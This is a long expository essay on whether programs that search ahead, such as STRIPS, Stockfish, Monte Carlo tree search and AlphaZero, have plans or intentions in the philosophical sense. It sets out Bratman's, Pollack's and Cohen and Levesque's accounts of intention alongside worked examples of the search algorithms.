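# Search without intention: whether looking ahead makes a program a planning agent

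## Two things called a plan

Computer scientists and philosophers both study planning. In computer science, planning means designing programs that work out in advance a series of actions leading to a goal, and this work dates back to the late 1960s. Philosophers of action study how people decide ahead of time what to do and then mostly do it. Whether a planning program has plans in the way a person does depends largely on what "plan" means.

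A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. While it runs, it displays the best play it currently predicts, in this case a line of ten moves, five for each side. Fabrizio Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a traveller who plans a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical and has already bought the train tickets and booked a hotel. People speak of a plan in both cases, and the word seems to have the same meaning. A commentator will say that the engine plans to trade queens and push its pawn, and a friend will say that the traveller plans to be in New York on Saturday.

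The steps can be printed in both cases. The engine's line is already on the screen, and the traveller's sheet would list hers: take the morning train, check in at the hotel, be at the theatre by seven. A stranger who picked that sheet up from the station floor would have every step but still have no trip planned, because only the traveller intends to go.

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account of intention is the starting point for much of the later literature, noted the ambiguity in a footnote to *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984). He observes that talk about plans is sometimes about states of a person and sometimes about an abstract structure, "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions, perhaps". A partial function is a rule that pairs some inputs with outputs and has nothing for the rest. The engine's line fits this description fairly well. If the engine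 is playing White and it is White's turn, the line pairs the present position with a move, pairs the position after Black's expected reply with another move, and so on for five positions. It gives nothing for any other position. Bratman adds that a careful writer might keep "plan" for the structure and "having a plan" for the state of mind, but he finds this awkward in practice and uses "plan" for the state. The terms "recipe", for the structure, and "adopted plan", for the state, make the same distinction less awkwardly.

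### Knowing a plan and having one

The computer scientist Martha Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, came to the distinction through a practical problem. She was building a small program to answer questions about computer mail, including some that rested on mistakes. In one of her examples, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the permissions so that only faculty can read it. If Tom is the system manager, a helpful reply gives the command and adds that it will not keep him out, because file permissions do not apply to system managers. To produce that reply, the program has to represent both the user's plan, including which step the user expects to bring about which result, and the fact that the plan will fail. Earlier programs of this sort used one set of facts about actions for both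 parties, so they had no principled way to attribute to a user a plan that would not work.

So the answering program holds the whole recipe, but the plan is the user's. Pollack distinguishes the data-structure view of plans from the mental phenomenon view. She puts the main tradition of AI planning on the data-structure side, including the work of Fikes and Nilsson, who designed the early planner STRIPS. In that tradition, a plan is a structure of actions that achieves a specified result if someone performs it in the right conditions. On the mental phenomenon view, a plan is a particular arrangement of somebody's beliefs and intentions. Her example is a plan to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling by looking up the hospital's number, calling, asking for Kathy's room, and saying "How are you doing?" The caller doesn't know that Kathy has already gone home. The sequence of actions no longer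 reaches the goal, but the caller still has a plan, because she believes the sequence will work and intends to carry it out.

Her definition of having a plan has six clauses, three about belief and three about intention. To have a plan to do something through a set of acts, a person must believe that she can carry out each act, that carrying them all out will amount to doing the thing, and that each act plays a part. She must also intend each act, intend the set as her way of doing the thing, and intend each act to play its part. Grosz and Kraus (1996) reduce these to two kinds of belief and two kinds of intention in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, a study of plans that several people share. Under either version, someone who has the beliefs without the intentions knows a plan for doing the thing and thinks she could carry it out, but she does not have a plan to do it.

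Pollack argues in a later essay, "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes" (1990), that one can know a plan without having it. Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, summarise the essay as arguing that a plan is a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object, and they remark that researchers had until then paid far more attention to the objects than to the attitudes. Lochbaum, Grosz and Sidner (1990), in *Models of Plans to Support Communication*, take the word "recipe" from the same essay and use it for what people know when they know a way of doing something. In their main example, a network manager and an assistant discuss how to upgrade an overloaded switch in a computer network. One recipe is to divert the switch's traffic and replace it, and the other is to add capacity to it, provided it has room for more. The assistant reports that the switch is already at full capacity,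 and the manager decides to replace it. She then has one plan, though she may still know both recipes.

An agent may also have an adopted plan before it has a recipe. In an example from Grosz and Kraus, Kate has decided to make mushroom puffs as an appetiser but has not yet chosen a recipe, in either the cooking sense or Pollack's. In another, she buys a bicycle that comes in pieces in a box, and she knows only that the assembly instructions are inside. Grosz and Kraus count her as having a partial plan before she knows any sequence of actions that would carry it out. If they are right, a recipe is neither sufficient for an adopted plan nor necessary at the start.

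The plans that AI planners produce are recipes. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), who combined the philosophy of intention with program design, note that builders had typically made planning systems construct plans before, and separately from, carrying them out. Another program, a robot or a person may then carry out the plan or ignore it. In their own proposed design, as Cariani describes it, the program keeps a library of all the plans available to it and stores its intentions, the second kind of plan, elsewhere. Whether these stored items are really intentions is a separate question, but the designers saw that storing a plan is different from deciding to carry it out.

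### The inference from search to intention

The argument from search to agency uses a few ordinary words, most of which the traveller can illustrate. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock (not Martha Pollack) defines an agent as an entity that acts upon the world. An action is something the agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it. Raising a hand to greet a friend is an action, but the same hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain is not. The traveller's goal is the outcome she is after, an evening at the theatre. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, for instance that the train leaves at nine. Her desires are what she wants, and they can conflict harmlessly. She may want to see the musical and also want to hear a favourite singer who is performing at home that same night. To intend something is to be settled on doing it, and she cannot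 sensibly settle on both.

With those words in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. The system searches over future states: using a model of the world, it computes what various sequences of actions would lead to, and then chooses among them.
2. Searching over future states is planning.
3. Whatever plans has plans and intentions.
4. So the system is a planning agent.

Step one is true of many programs. The problem is that "planning" can change its meaning between steps two and three. In step two it most naturally means working out a recipe. Step three is plausible if it means settling on a course of action, since someone who has settled on going to New York does have a plan and an intention. If the word means working out a recipe in both steps, step three looks false even of people. A newspaper's chess columnist may spend the morning searching over future positions to find the best ten-move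 line for White in a game between two strangers, yet she has no intention of playing any of the moves. Her other intentions, such as finishing the column, did not come from the search. If the word means settling on a course of action in both steps, step three becomes nearly a truism, but step two needs an argument that nobody has yet given.

Some researchers knowingly accept the thin reading of step two. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised conference abstract from 2026, defines planning as "simulation of outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment". The definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn the value of actions by comparing what happened with what they expected. The supporting evidence comes from experiments in which people make a choice that affects, with some probability, which options they face next. When the experimenter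 changes those probabilities or the rewards at the second stage, people's first choices shift to match. The abstract takes this as evidence that people simulate the second stage before making their first choice, and the inference seems reasonable.

The definition is also meant to challenge Bratman, for whom an intention ends deliberation about what to do and opens the question of how to do it. According to the abstract, if planning is simulation, then it is itself the deliberation, and the agent selects ends and means together, so choosing to get a drink and choosing how to move the arm towards it are part of one calculation. If this is correct, step two is true more or less by definition. Step three still lacks support, because even if intentions form at best at the same time as planning, it doesn't follow that every simulation produces one. Someone can simulate a holiday in detail, for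 example, without forming an intention to take it.

Pollock objects to step two for a different reason. He thinks planning theorists were too quick to identify planning with a kind of search, a picture he calls "elegant but simplistic". A traditional search program looks for a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach the goal if its information is correct, whereas people nearly always plan with incomplete information and are content with a sequence that will probably work. This objection has little to do with the two senses of "plan", and it has less force against programs that weigh probabilities, as many now do. Pollock does not dispute the general drift of steps three and four, since he holds that making and executing plans is the essence of a rational agent, but he doubts that the search programs of his day did enough of this.

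Being a planning agent also takes more than a single intention. A planning agent organises its conduct over time through intentions it holds, fills in and revises. Bratman's later essay *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes this pattern in people. Partial plans they made earlier settle some questions about the future, raise new questions about means, rule out some of the answers, and guide what they do. A program could conceivably have one isolated intention without anything like this pattern.

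An ambiguous argument can still have a true conclusion. A defender can reply that search plays the same role in some programs as settling on something plays in people, or that a person's settling on something is only a search followed by a readiness to act on the result. Either reply would supply the missing link between steps two and three, but would need its own argument.

### Sceptics, believers and what depends on the answer

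Philosophers disagree about whether artificial systems act at all, let alone plan. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Hong Yu Wong (2025) divides the debate into sceptics and believers. Sceptics treat "the program decided to castle" like "the volcano destroyed the village", as a manner of speaking that doesn't imply agency. Believers include most of the people who build the systems. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but it doesn't defend the claim that the systems are agents. Wong finds this odd, because AI researchers have been much more cautious about whether their programs understand anything, and the two questions seem similar.

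He also separates two questions that philosophers tend to treat as one. The first is whether a particular piece of behaviour is an action or merely something that happened, and the second is whether the system is an agent at all. Nobody needs to raise the second question about healthy adult humans, so philosophers of action have mostly gone straight to the first. For a chess engine, the second question has to come first, because there is little point in asking whether the engine moved its knight intentionally if it is not the sort of thing that can act.

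There are broadly two ways to judge whether something is an agent. An observer can ask whether its behaviour makes sense only if an agent produced it, or look inside for the kind of mechanism that agency requires. Wong concludes that any verdict needs both. Behaviour alone is an unreliable guide, because people see agency in geometric shapes moving about a screen, as a well-known 1944 experiment showed. Looking only at the mechanism risks favouring whatever mechanisms humans happen to have. Classical search programs are a convenient test because their mechanism can be inspected in a way that a brain's cannot, so the dispute can be about whether that mechanism is enough for agency.

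The answer matters partly because it affects what we can predict. In Wong's example, someone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her physiology. An adopted plan supports predictions of the same sort, and often firmer ones, whereas a recipe that someone merely knows supports hardly any. The answer also matters for responsibility, because whether a person did something voluntarily is morally important. Bratman wants a theory of intention that lets this concern influence which actions we classify as intentional without distorting our account of what is in people's minds. The connection with moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake, is looser. Wong mentions only that concern for animal rights has made it more pressing to know which animals are agents, and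 it would take a further argument to show that agents have interests that count.

A program that only searches may lack three things that an adopted plan seems to involve. The first is commitment, the tendency of a decision to last and to shape later thinking. Pollack knowingly left it out of her six clauses because a question-answering program could usually manage without it. The second is a goal of the system's own, since someone else normally specifies what a planner is to achieve. The third is having other concerns that the plan must fit around. A chess engine has no concerns besides chess, whereas the traveller has to fit her trip around work on Monday and feeding her cat.

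## How planners and chess engines look ahead

The argument from search to agency begins with programs that search over future states. Computer scientists call this lookahead search, or forward search. A classical planner returns a whole sequence of actions, whereas a chess engine returns a single move and searches again on its next turn. These programs also differ in how much of the work they keep afterwards, which matters here because an adopted plan lasts.

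### Classical planning

A planner needs a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that used these inputs to plan how a robot could rearrange boxes and move between rooms.

STRIPS represents a state of the world as a set of statements in formal logic, such as "the robot is at location a" and "box 1 is at location b". Each action has preconditions, statements that must hold before the robot can perform it. It also has a delete list of statements that may stop being true and an add list of statements that become true. For example, the robot can push a box from one place to another only if both are at the first place. The push deletes the statements that they are at the first place and adds statements that they are at the second.

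Anything the two lists leave out stays as it was. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was finished, explains how much work this convention saves. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as one long logical proof and needed extra axioms for the things an action did not change. If the robot moved and the position of a box mattered later, the system might have to prove that the box was still where it had been. Researchers call this the frame problem. The STRIPS program avoided it by assumption. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) admit that their solution was "vague and flawed", although most planning research built on it for many years.

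The simplest way to search is to apply every available action to the starting state, then to each resulting state, and so on until a state satisfies the goal. A robot usually has too many actions for this to be practical. STRIPS instead works from the difference between the present state and the goal, a strategy its designers took from an older program called GPS. A theorem prover tries to prove that the goal already holds. If it fails, the unfinished proof shows which facts are missing, and STRIPS looks for an action that would add one of them. The preconditions of that action become a subgoal, which the program treats in the same way.

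Fikes and Nilsson work through a problem in which a robot must bring three boxes together at any one location. The robot starts at location a, with box 1 at b, box 2 at c and box 3 at d. Having the boxes together is the program's goal specification, the part of a program or its input that defines which outcomes count as success. The robot can move between locations, and it can push a box that is at the same location as itself.

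The theorem prover cannot prove that the boxes are together. Since box 1 is at b, one way to achieve the goal is to bring the other two there. If this fails, the program can return to other options. Pushing box 2 to b would supply one of the missing facts, but the robot has to be at c to do that, and it is at a. Being at c becomes a subgoal, which going from a to c would achieve. The robot can do this immediately, so STRIPS applies the action to its description of the world, applies the push, and then tests the original goal again. Box 3 is still at d and the robot is now at b, so the program repeats these steps for box 3. The states along the way are as follows:

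| Action | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c | d |
| Go from a to c | c | b | c | d |
| Push box 2 from c to b | b | b | b | d |
| Go from b to d | d | b | b | d |
| Push box 3 from d to b | b | b | b | b |

The theorem prover can now prove the goal, and the program returns the four actions in the left-hand column. STRIPS selected the push of box 2 before it selected the walk to c, so it can select actions in a different order from the finished plan.

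No box has moved at this point, because planning uses only operators, which change the program's description of the world. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator from the routine that makes the robot do something. Other software carried out the plan on the robot, Shakey.

While it runs, STRIPS builds a search tree, a branching record of the states it has considered and the actions that link them. Each entry also lists the goals still to achieve. A description of the world could contain hundreds of statements, so the program stores each new state as a short list of differences from the starting one. The answer gives the four actions without the subgoals that led to them, the unfinished proofs or the abandoned branches.

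STRIPS accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so its plans are not always good. In one test, the robot had to turn on a light switch too high for it to reach. STRIPS took 113 seconds, 83 of them on proofs, and built a tree of 21 entries. Its plan was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push the box to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. The first climb achieves nothing. STRIPS appears to have put the robot on the box before dealing with the condition that the box be next to the switch, and the robot can only push from the floor. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the poor plan to a search that tends to go deep along one branch before trying others.

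STRIPS also assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions take no time, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. Later planners relaxed these assumptions, but the basic problem still has the same form. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what each action does in each state, a starting state and a set of goal states. Some of the systems they survey use a language model to translate a request in ordinary language into a formal problem of this kind. A classical planner then solves it, and the language model translates the solution back.

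### Minimax and alpha-beta

Chess adds an opponent who chooses every second move and wants the opposite result. Minimax, the traditional search method for such games, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. The program then chooses the move with the best worst-case outcome.

Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 9 to the program, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 5 and 6. A is worth only 3, because the opponent would choose the reply worth 3 over the one worth 9. By the same reasoning B is worth 5, so the program picks B. The sequence of best moves it currently predicts for both sides, called its principal variation, is B followed by the reply worth 5. A ply is one move by one player, so this search is two plies deep.

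Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program examines B first and finds it is worth 5. It then turns to A, and the first reply it examines is the one worth 3. The opponent can hold A to 3 or less, so A cannot be better than B whatever the other reply is worth, and the program skips that reply. How much work it saves depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine all four replies, because after seeing a first reply to B worth 5, it could not yet tell whether B was better or worse than 3.

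When strong moves are examined first, alpha-beta roughly halves the exponent in the number of positions to examine, as Salamone explains in an essay on chess engines. Salamone cites an analysis of 2.5 million games that found an average of about 31 legal moves per position. At that rate, there are about 850 billion ways to play the next eight plies, and halving the exponent reduces this to less than a million.

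A program can rarely search to the end of a chess game. It stops somewhere and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, which is a rule or network. The scores of all earlier positions depend on these, so where the search stops can change the move the program chooses. Salamone gives an example from Hans Berliner, a chess player and computer scientist, in which the program plays White and is bound to lose a bishop. White can push a pawn to attack a knight, and Black has to deal with that first. This delays the loss of the bishop until after the last move searched, so the program scores the position as if the bishop were safe and plays the useless pawn move. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

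Stockfish, an open-source program that has been the strongest chess engine for years, uses alpha-beta with many refinements. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) describes how version 14 searches. It starts with a shallow search and repeats it at greater and greater depth, a method called iterative deepening. The repetition takes less extra computation than one might expect, because each pass shows which moves look best, and alpha-beta works better when it examines good moves first. Iterative deepening also gives the program a move to play whenever its time runs out.

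Stockfish does not search every line to the same depth. If a position scores far below what a player can already guarantee elsewhere, the program may drop everything that follows from it. It also searches moves late in its list less deeply, on the assumption that the list is ordered roughly right. A reported depth of 40 is nominal, since some lines go further and many stop much sooner. These shortcuts can hide a good move for a while, but each has limits, so a deep enough search will find it.

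Stockfish's evaluation has changed more than its search. Up to version 11, the evaluation was a formula that programmers wrote using chess concepts, such as where the pieces stand and how active they are. Version 12 introduced a small neural network trained to predict the score that the old formula would give after a moderately deep search. In a sense, the network compresses some search into a single evaluation. The developers removed the handwritten formula in version 16.1, in 2024. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained a new network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that searches differently.

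Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so Stockfish also stores positions in a large table, called a transposition table, to avoid repeating searches. Each entry records a position's score, the depth of the search that produced it, and usually the best move found. When the search reaches a stored position again, it can reuse the score if the earlier search went deep enough. Otherwise, it can still try the stored move first. As the table fills up, new entries replace old ones.

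The user gives Stockfish a position and a time limit, and the program returns a move, a score and a principal variation. In a real game, the variation may be twenty or thirty plies long. Like the two-ply line in the small example, it is a prediction of what follows if both sides play the moves that the current search rates best.

### Monte Carlo tree search

For many years minimax worked badly for the board game Go, which has far more legal moves per turn than chess. Go also lacked a reliable evaluation function, because it is hard to tell who is winning halfway through a game. Monte Carlo tree search avoids the need for one by estimating a position's worth from many sampled continuations. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) points out that the basic form of the method needs only the results of finished games.

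The search tree starts with the current position, and the program then repeats four steps. In selection, it follows the tree from the current position, choosing each move by a fixed rule, until it reaches the edge of the tree. In expansion, it adds a new position there. In simulation, it plays from the new position to the end of the game, choosing moves at random in the simplest version. In backup, it adds the result to the running average of every position it passed through. After some number of rounds, it plays a move in the actual game. More rounds generally give a better move, but the program can stop at any time.

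The rule for selection has to strike a balance. If the program always followed the move with the best average so far, it might miss a better one that had been unlucky in its first few simulations. If it tried all moves equally, it would waste most of its time on bad ones. A gambler with a row of slot machines has the same difficulty, and statisticians had already studied that case. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, a paper from 2006, applied a rule for slot machines at every position in the tree. They called the result UCT. In its usual form, the program selects the move with the highest value of

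Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The second term is large for moves that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, and it rises slowly while the search is busy with other moves.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 10 times, trying move A six times with an average of 0.6 and move B four times with an average of 0.5. Let c be 1.4, close to the square root of 2 that the original slot-machine rule implies. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30.

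- A scores 0.6 + 1.4 × √(2.30 / 6), which is about 1.47.
- B scores 0.5 + 1.4 × √(2.30 / 4), which is about 1.56.

The program therefore explores B next, although A has the better average. If that simulation ends in a loss (0), B's average drops to 0.4 and its score to about 1.37, while A's score rises to about 1.49, so the search goes back to A. If it ends in a win (1), B's average rises to 0.6 and the search tries B again.

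When time runs out, the program chooses which move to play by a different rule from the one it uses to explore. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version plays the move with the highest average, and other versions play the one with the most tries. In the example above, A has both, so either version would play it. In a two-player game, the program also has to reverse the sign of the averages on the opponent's turns, so that the search follows moves that are good for the opponent.

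Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of returning the wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on artificial games with random values, some 20 moves long with two options per turn, others eight moves long with eight options per turn. UCT needed about as much work as alpha-beta to settle on the correct move. Plain sampling, which tries all moves equally often, was still making a significant number of mistakes when the test ended.

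AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, replaced the random games with a neural network. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates who will win. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program backs up the value just as the older method backed up the result of a simulated game. AlphaZero, its successor, used much the same search for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

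The move probabilities change the selection rule. AlphaZero selects the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the network gives the move, and C is a factor that grows slowly during the search. Take the earlier figures again, keep the constant at 1.4, and suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A now scores about 1.11 and B about 0.68, so the program explores A next, where the UCT rule chose B. The network's first impression steers the search until the results of the search itself start to outweigh it.

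The network also learns from the search. During training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days, running 1,600 simulations for each move. After each round of games, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the share of simulations each move had received and its values were closer to the actual results. A longer run with a larger network produced a program rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, compared with 3,055 for the same network without any search. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four.

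Researchers now use Monte Carlo tree search with language models too. In *PlanU*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe systems in which the model both suggests actions and predicts the resulting states. Their own version stores a range of possible returns for each action instead of an average, which helps when an action sometimes fails.

### Two engines on one position

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, so volunteers built a similar open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network adds a third output, an estimate of how many plies are left in the game. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela and Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a chess problem that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen wrote in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett made it famous in 1987, when he showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, could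 solve it.

White can force checkmate in 29 plies, but the route looks bad. White, already behind in material, starts with a knight check on f6 and two moves later gives a bishop check that lets Black capture the knight. The original puzzle had a flaw that let Black escape the checkmate, so the main comparison uses a corrected version. The table shows how the two engines rated some of White's possible first moves in the corrected version, averaged over five runs.

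| First move | Win probability, Stockfish | Win probability, Leela | Initial probability from Leela's network | Share of Leela's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight check on f6 (wins) | 100% | 4.86% | 7.40% | 0.36% |
| Knight takes on e3 | 13.0% | 3.01% | 15.75% | 92.35% |
| Promote pawn to rook | 7.9% | 5.86% | 3.11% | 0.53% |
| Promote pawn to queen | 7.8% | 5.02% | 13.33% | 1.27% |

Stockfish solved the puzzle after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. It had to reach a nominal depth of about 40 to find a checkmate 29 plies away, probably because the bishop check came late in its list of moves, where the program searches less deeply. On the original version, a search to depth 30 did not rank the knight check among the five best moves, and it gave the best of those five an 11% chance of winning. At depth 39, the knight check ranked first, with about a 94% chance of winning.

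Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the checkmate. More than nine tenths of that search went into the capture on e3, which its network had rated more than twice as likely to be the best move as the winning knight check. Once all the moves looked losing, Leela's estimate of the remaining plies seems to have favoured the capture further, because the estimate was highest for that move. Only about 216,000 positions came after the knight check, and the line Leela predicted there departed from the solution at White's third move. When Maharaj and colleagues played the knight check for it, Leela found the checkmate after about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point.

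Hardware doesn't explain Leela's failure, because Maharaj and colleagues estimated that they had given it about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. The engines run on different kinds of chip, so they based the estimate on a comparison with the engines' speeds at a major engine tournament. One famously difficult position can't show which engine is better, and both have changed since 2022. But the comparison does show that we learn little about a program from knowing that it looks ahead. Stockfish spread its effort widely and eventually reached the unlikely line, while Leela put nearly all of its effort into one plausible move and never followed the winning line far enough.

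### What each program keeps

Some of this computation may still be in memory when the next action is due. The table lists what typically remains.

| Program | Result of a search | Kept for the next action | Discarded or not reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | A complete sequence of actions | The rest of the sequence, if other software stores it | Subgoals, unfinished proofs, unused branches |
| Stockfish | A move, a score and a principal variation | The table of stored positions, and some statistics for ordering moves | The search tree, and the principal variation as a sequence to follow |
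| Basic Monte Carlo tree search | A move | Nothing | The whole tree and its averages |
| AlphaZero | A move, with the number of tries for each alternative | The part of the tree below the moves actually played | The branches below all other moves |

The planner's output covers several actions, so it can still be useful after the first one is carried out. In Cao and colleagues' terms, STRIPS does open-loop planning, which means it works out the whole sequence from the starting state. A chess engine does closed-loop planning, choosing each move after the opponent has moved.

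AlphaZero comes closest to continuing an earlier search. *mctx-az*, a software library that reproduces this feature, keeps the part of the tree that begins at the new position and starts the next search from it. Suppose a program runs 1,600 simulations, 900 of them go through the move it plays, and 500 of those go through the opponent's actual reply. The next search then begins with the results of about 500 simulations. If the opponent plays a move that the search had hardly tried, almost nothing carries over.

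Stockfish keeps a table of scores for individual positions from one search to the next. If the opponent makes the predicted reply, many of the positions in the next search will already be in the table, often with a best move attached. A user can clear the table before every move, and Stockfish will still play, though it will have to repeat some of its work. The new principal variation may well continue the old one, but only because the search has found the same moves again, and a slightly deeper search can replace the whole line. This matters to whether the engine is committed to anything.

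The network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed during a game. In AlphaZero's training, as Silver (2017) describes it, the updated weights carry over into later games. They contain what the program has learned about positions in general, but no record of the line of play it predicted on the previous move.

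## What it takes to have an intention

Whether anything these programs keep could count as an intention depends on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three ordinary uses of the word. A person can intend to do something later (bake a cake next week), do one thing with the intention of doing another (buy eggs with the intention of baking the cake), or do something intentionally (crack the eggs). Many theories take one of these uses as basic and explain the others in terms of it.

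### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman starts with intentions for the future. He developed his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and summarised it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). The usual approach had been to start with intentional action, such as a man raising his arm to hail a cab. The man wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. Bratman thinks that treating the man's intention as only the link between that desire, that belief and the movement ignores the effects intentions have before anyone acts. He therefore describes an intention by its roles, meaning its regular effects on later thought and action, and by the norms that apply to it.

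Bratman's main example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has formed it, when to go home is settled, and he can make other arrangements on the assumption that he will be on that flight. But he now has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out without comparing its price or comfort with anything else. Bratman calls this role of existing plans a "filter of admissibility". A cab and a bus both pass the filter, since he could take either after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the options that pass. Suppose he decides on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six o'clock, the intention will normally control what he does, and he will at least try to get one. In the meantime he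 doesn't keep asking whether Sunday was the right choice, because an intention resists reconsideration.

The plan is partial at every stage. When he settles on Sunday, he need not know how he will get to the airport. Plans can also leave the order of actions open, as Cariani points out. Someone planning meals may intend to buy pasta and oil without intending to pick up either one first. Plans are also hierarchical, with specific intentions serving more general ones. The traveller intends to take a cab to get to the airport, and to get to the airport so that he can fly home. If there are no cabs, he can switch to the bus and keep the rest of the plan.

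Bratman holds that rational plans must be consistent and means-end coherent. To be consistent, a person's plans must fit with one another and with what she believes. Means-end coherence requires her to work out the means by the time she needs them. If she plans to fly on Sunday, she can leave open on Friday how she will reach the airport, but she must settle it by the time she has to set out. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* also lists a norm called agglomerativity, which requires, roughly, that if someone intends each of two things, it should be rational for her to intend both together. Desires don't have to meet these demands, since they can conflict harmlessly.

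On Bratman's view, a person's intentions affect which options she considers, and she compares those options using her ordinary desires and beliefs. He rejects the seemingly simpler view that an intention gives her one more reason to do what she has decided, partly because of what he calls bootstrapping. If deciding always created a reason, someone who had made a foolish decision would gain a reason to carry it out, and that reason might be just enough to make the foolish action rational.

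### Why people need intentions

People could in principle decide everything at the last moment. One of the two main reasons Bratman gives for why they don't is that thinking takes time and effort, and people often have little of either to spare when they need to act. Bratman and colleagues add that the world can change while someone is still reasoning about it. A person who decides during a quiet hour on Friday can act on that decision when she is in a hurry on Sunday.

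The other reason is coordination. Bratman's wife can plan to meet him at the airport only if she can rely on his being on the flight. He has to coordinate with his later self in much the same way. Someone who starts writing a book makes early sacrifices that make sense only if she can expect not to drop the project at the first excuse. This second reason can hold without the first, since a creature that could think instantly and effortlessly would have no need to save time but might still need others to be able to rely on it.

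Constantly reopening decisions would defeat both purposes. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given present beliefs, and he saw no general reason to act as intended if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison can mislead by making intentions look less stable than they should be.

Suppose the man flying home learns on Saturday that a Monday flight is slightly cheaper. If he reconsidered everything, including his work on Monday and his wife's plans, he would find Monday a little better. Reconsidering would take an hour he would rather spend with his friend, though, and the saving isn't worth the hour. It can then be reasonable for him to fly on Sunday, even though he would reasonably have chosen Monday if he had reconsidered. Bratman considers this result central to the idea that intentions involve commitment.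 But if the man learned that the airport had closed, he would have to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend what he believes he can't do. If he learned that the Sunday flight had better seats, he would have no reason to reconsider.

People rarely work out whether reconsidering a plan is worth the trouble, since that would take time too. They rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they help a person get what she rationally wants in the long run, including the benefits of coordination. A good habit can make it reasonable to stick to a plan even when reconsidering would have turned out better. But Bratman holds that a person should reconsider if it becomes obvious to her that she would do better to change her plan and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

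A puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka tests this limit. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes illness but not death, and the money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking it. Edward McClennen argues that a rational person would form the intention and drink, because people who carry out such intentions as a matter of policy will end up richer. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly, so the limit applies. He allows that the designer of an artificial agent might reasonably choose McClennen's policy, since the designer cares only about how well the system does overall.

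### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put much of this theory into formal logic. As Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, explain, they wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate human action. They define intention in terms of belief, goals and time, by way of what they call a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition. With x for the agent, p for the outcome and the original word GOAL, it reads:

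(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ (BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p)))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "from now on". The definition has three parts:

- (GOAL x (LATER p)): x has the goal that p, which is not yet true, will become true.
- (BEL x ¬p): x believes that p is not true now.
- (BEFORE …): x will not give up the goal before coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

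Let p be the outcome that the man has flown home by midnight on Sunday. On Saturday he believes that he has not yet flown home, and he has the goal of doing so. If the goal is persistent, he will keep it until he believes that he is home or that he can no longer get there in time, for example because he has missed the last flight.

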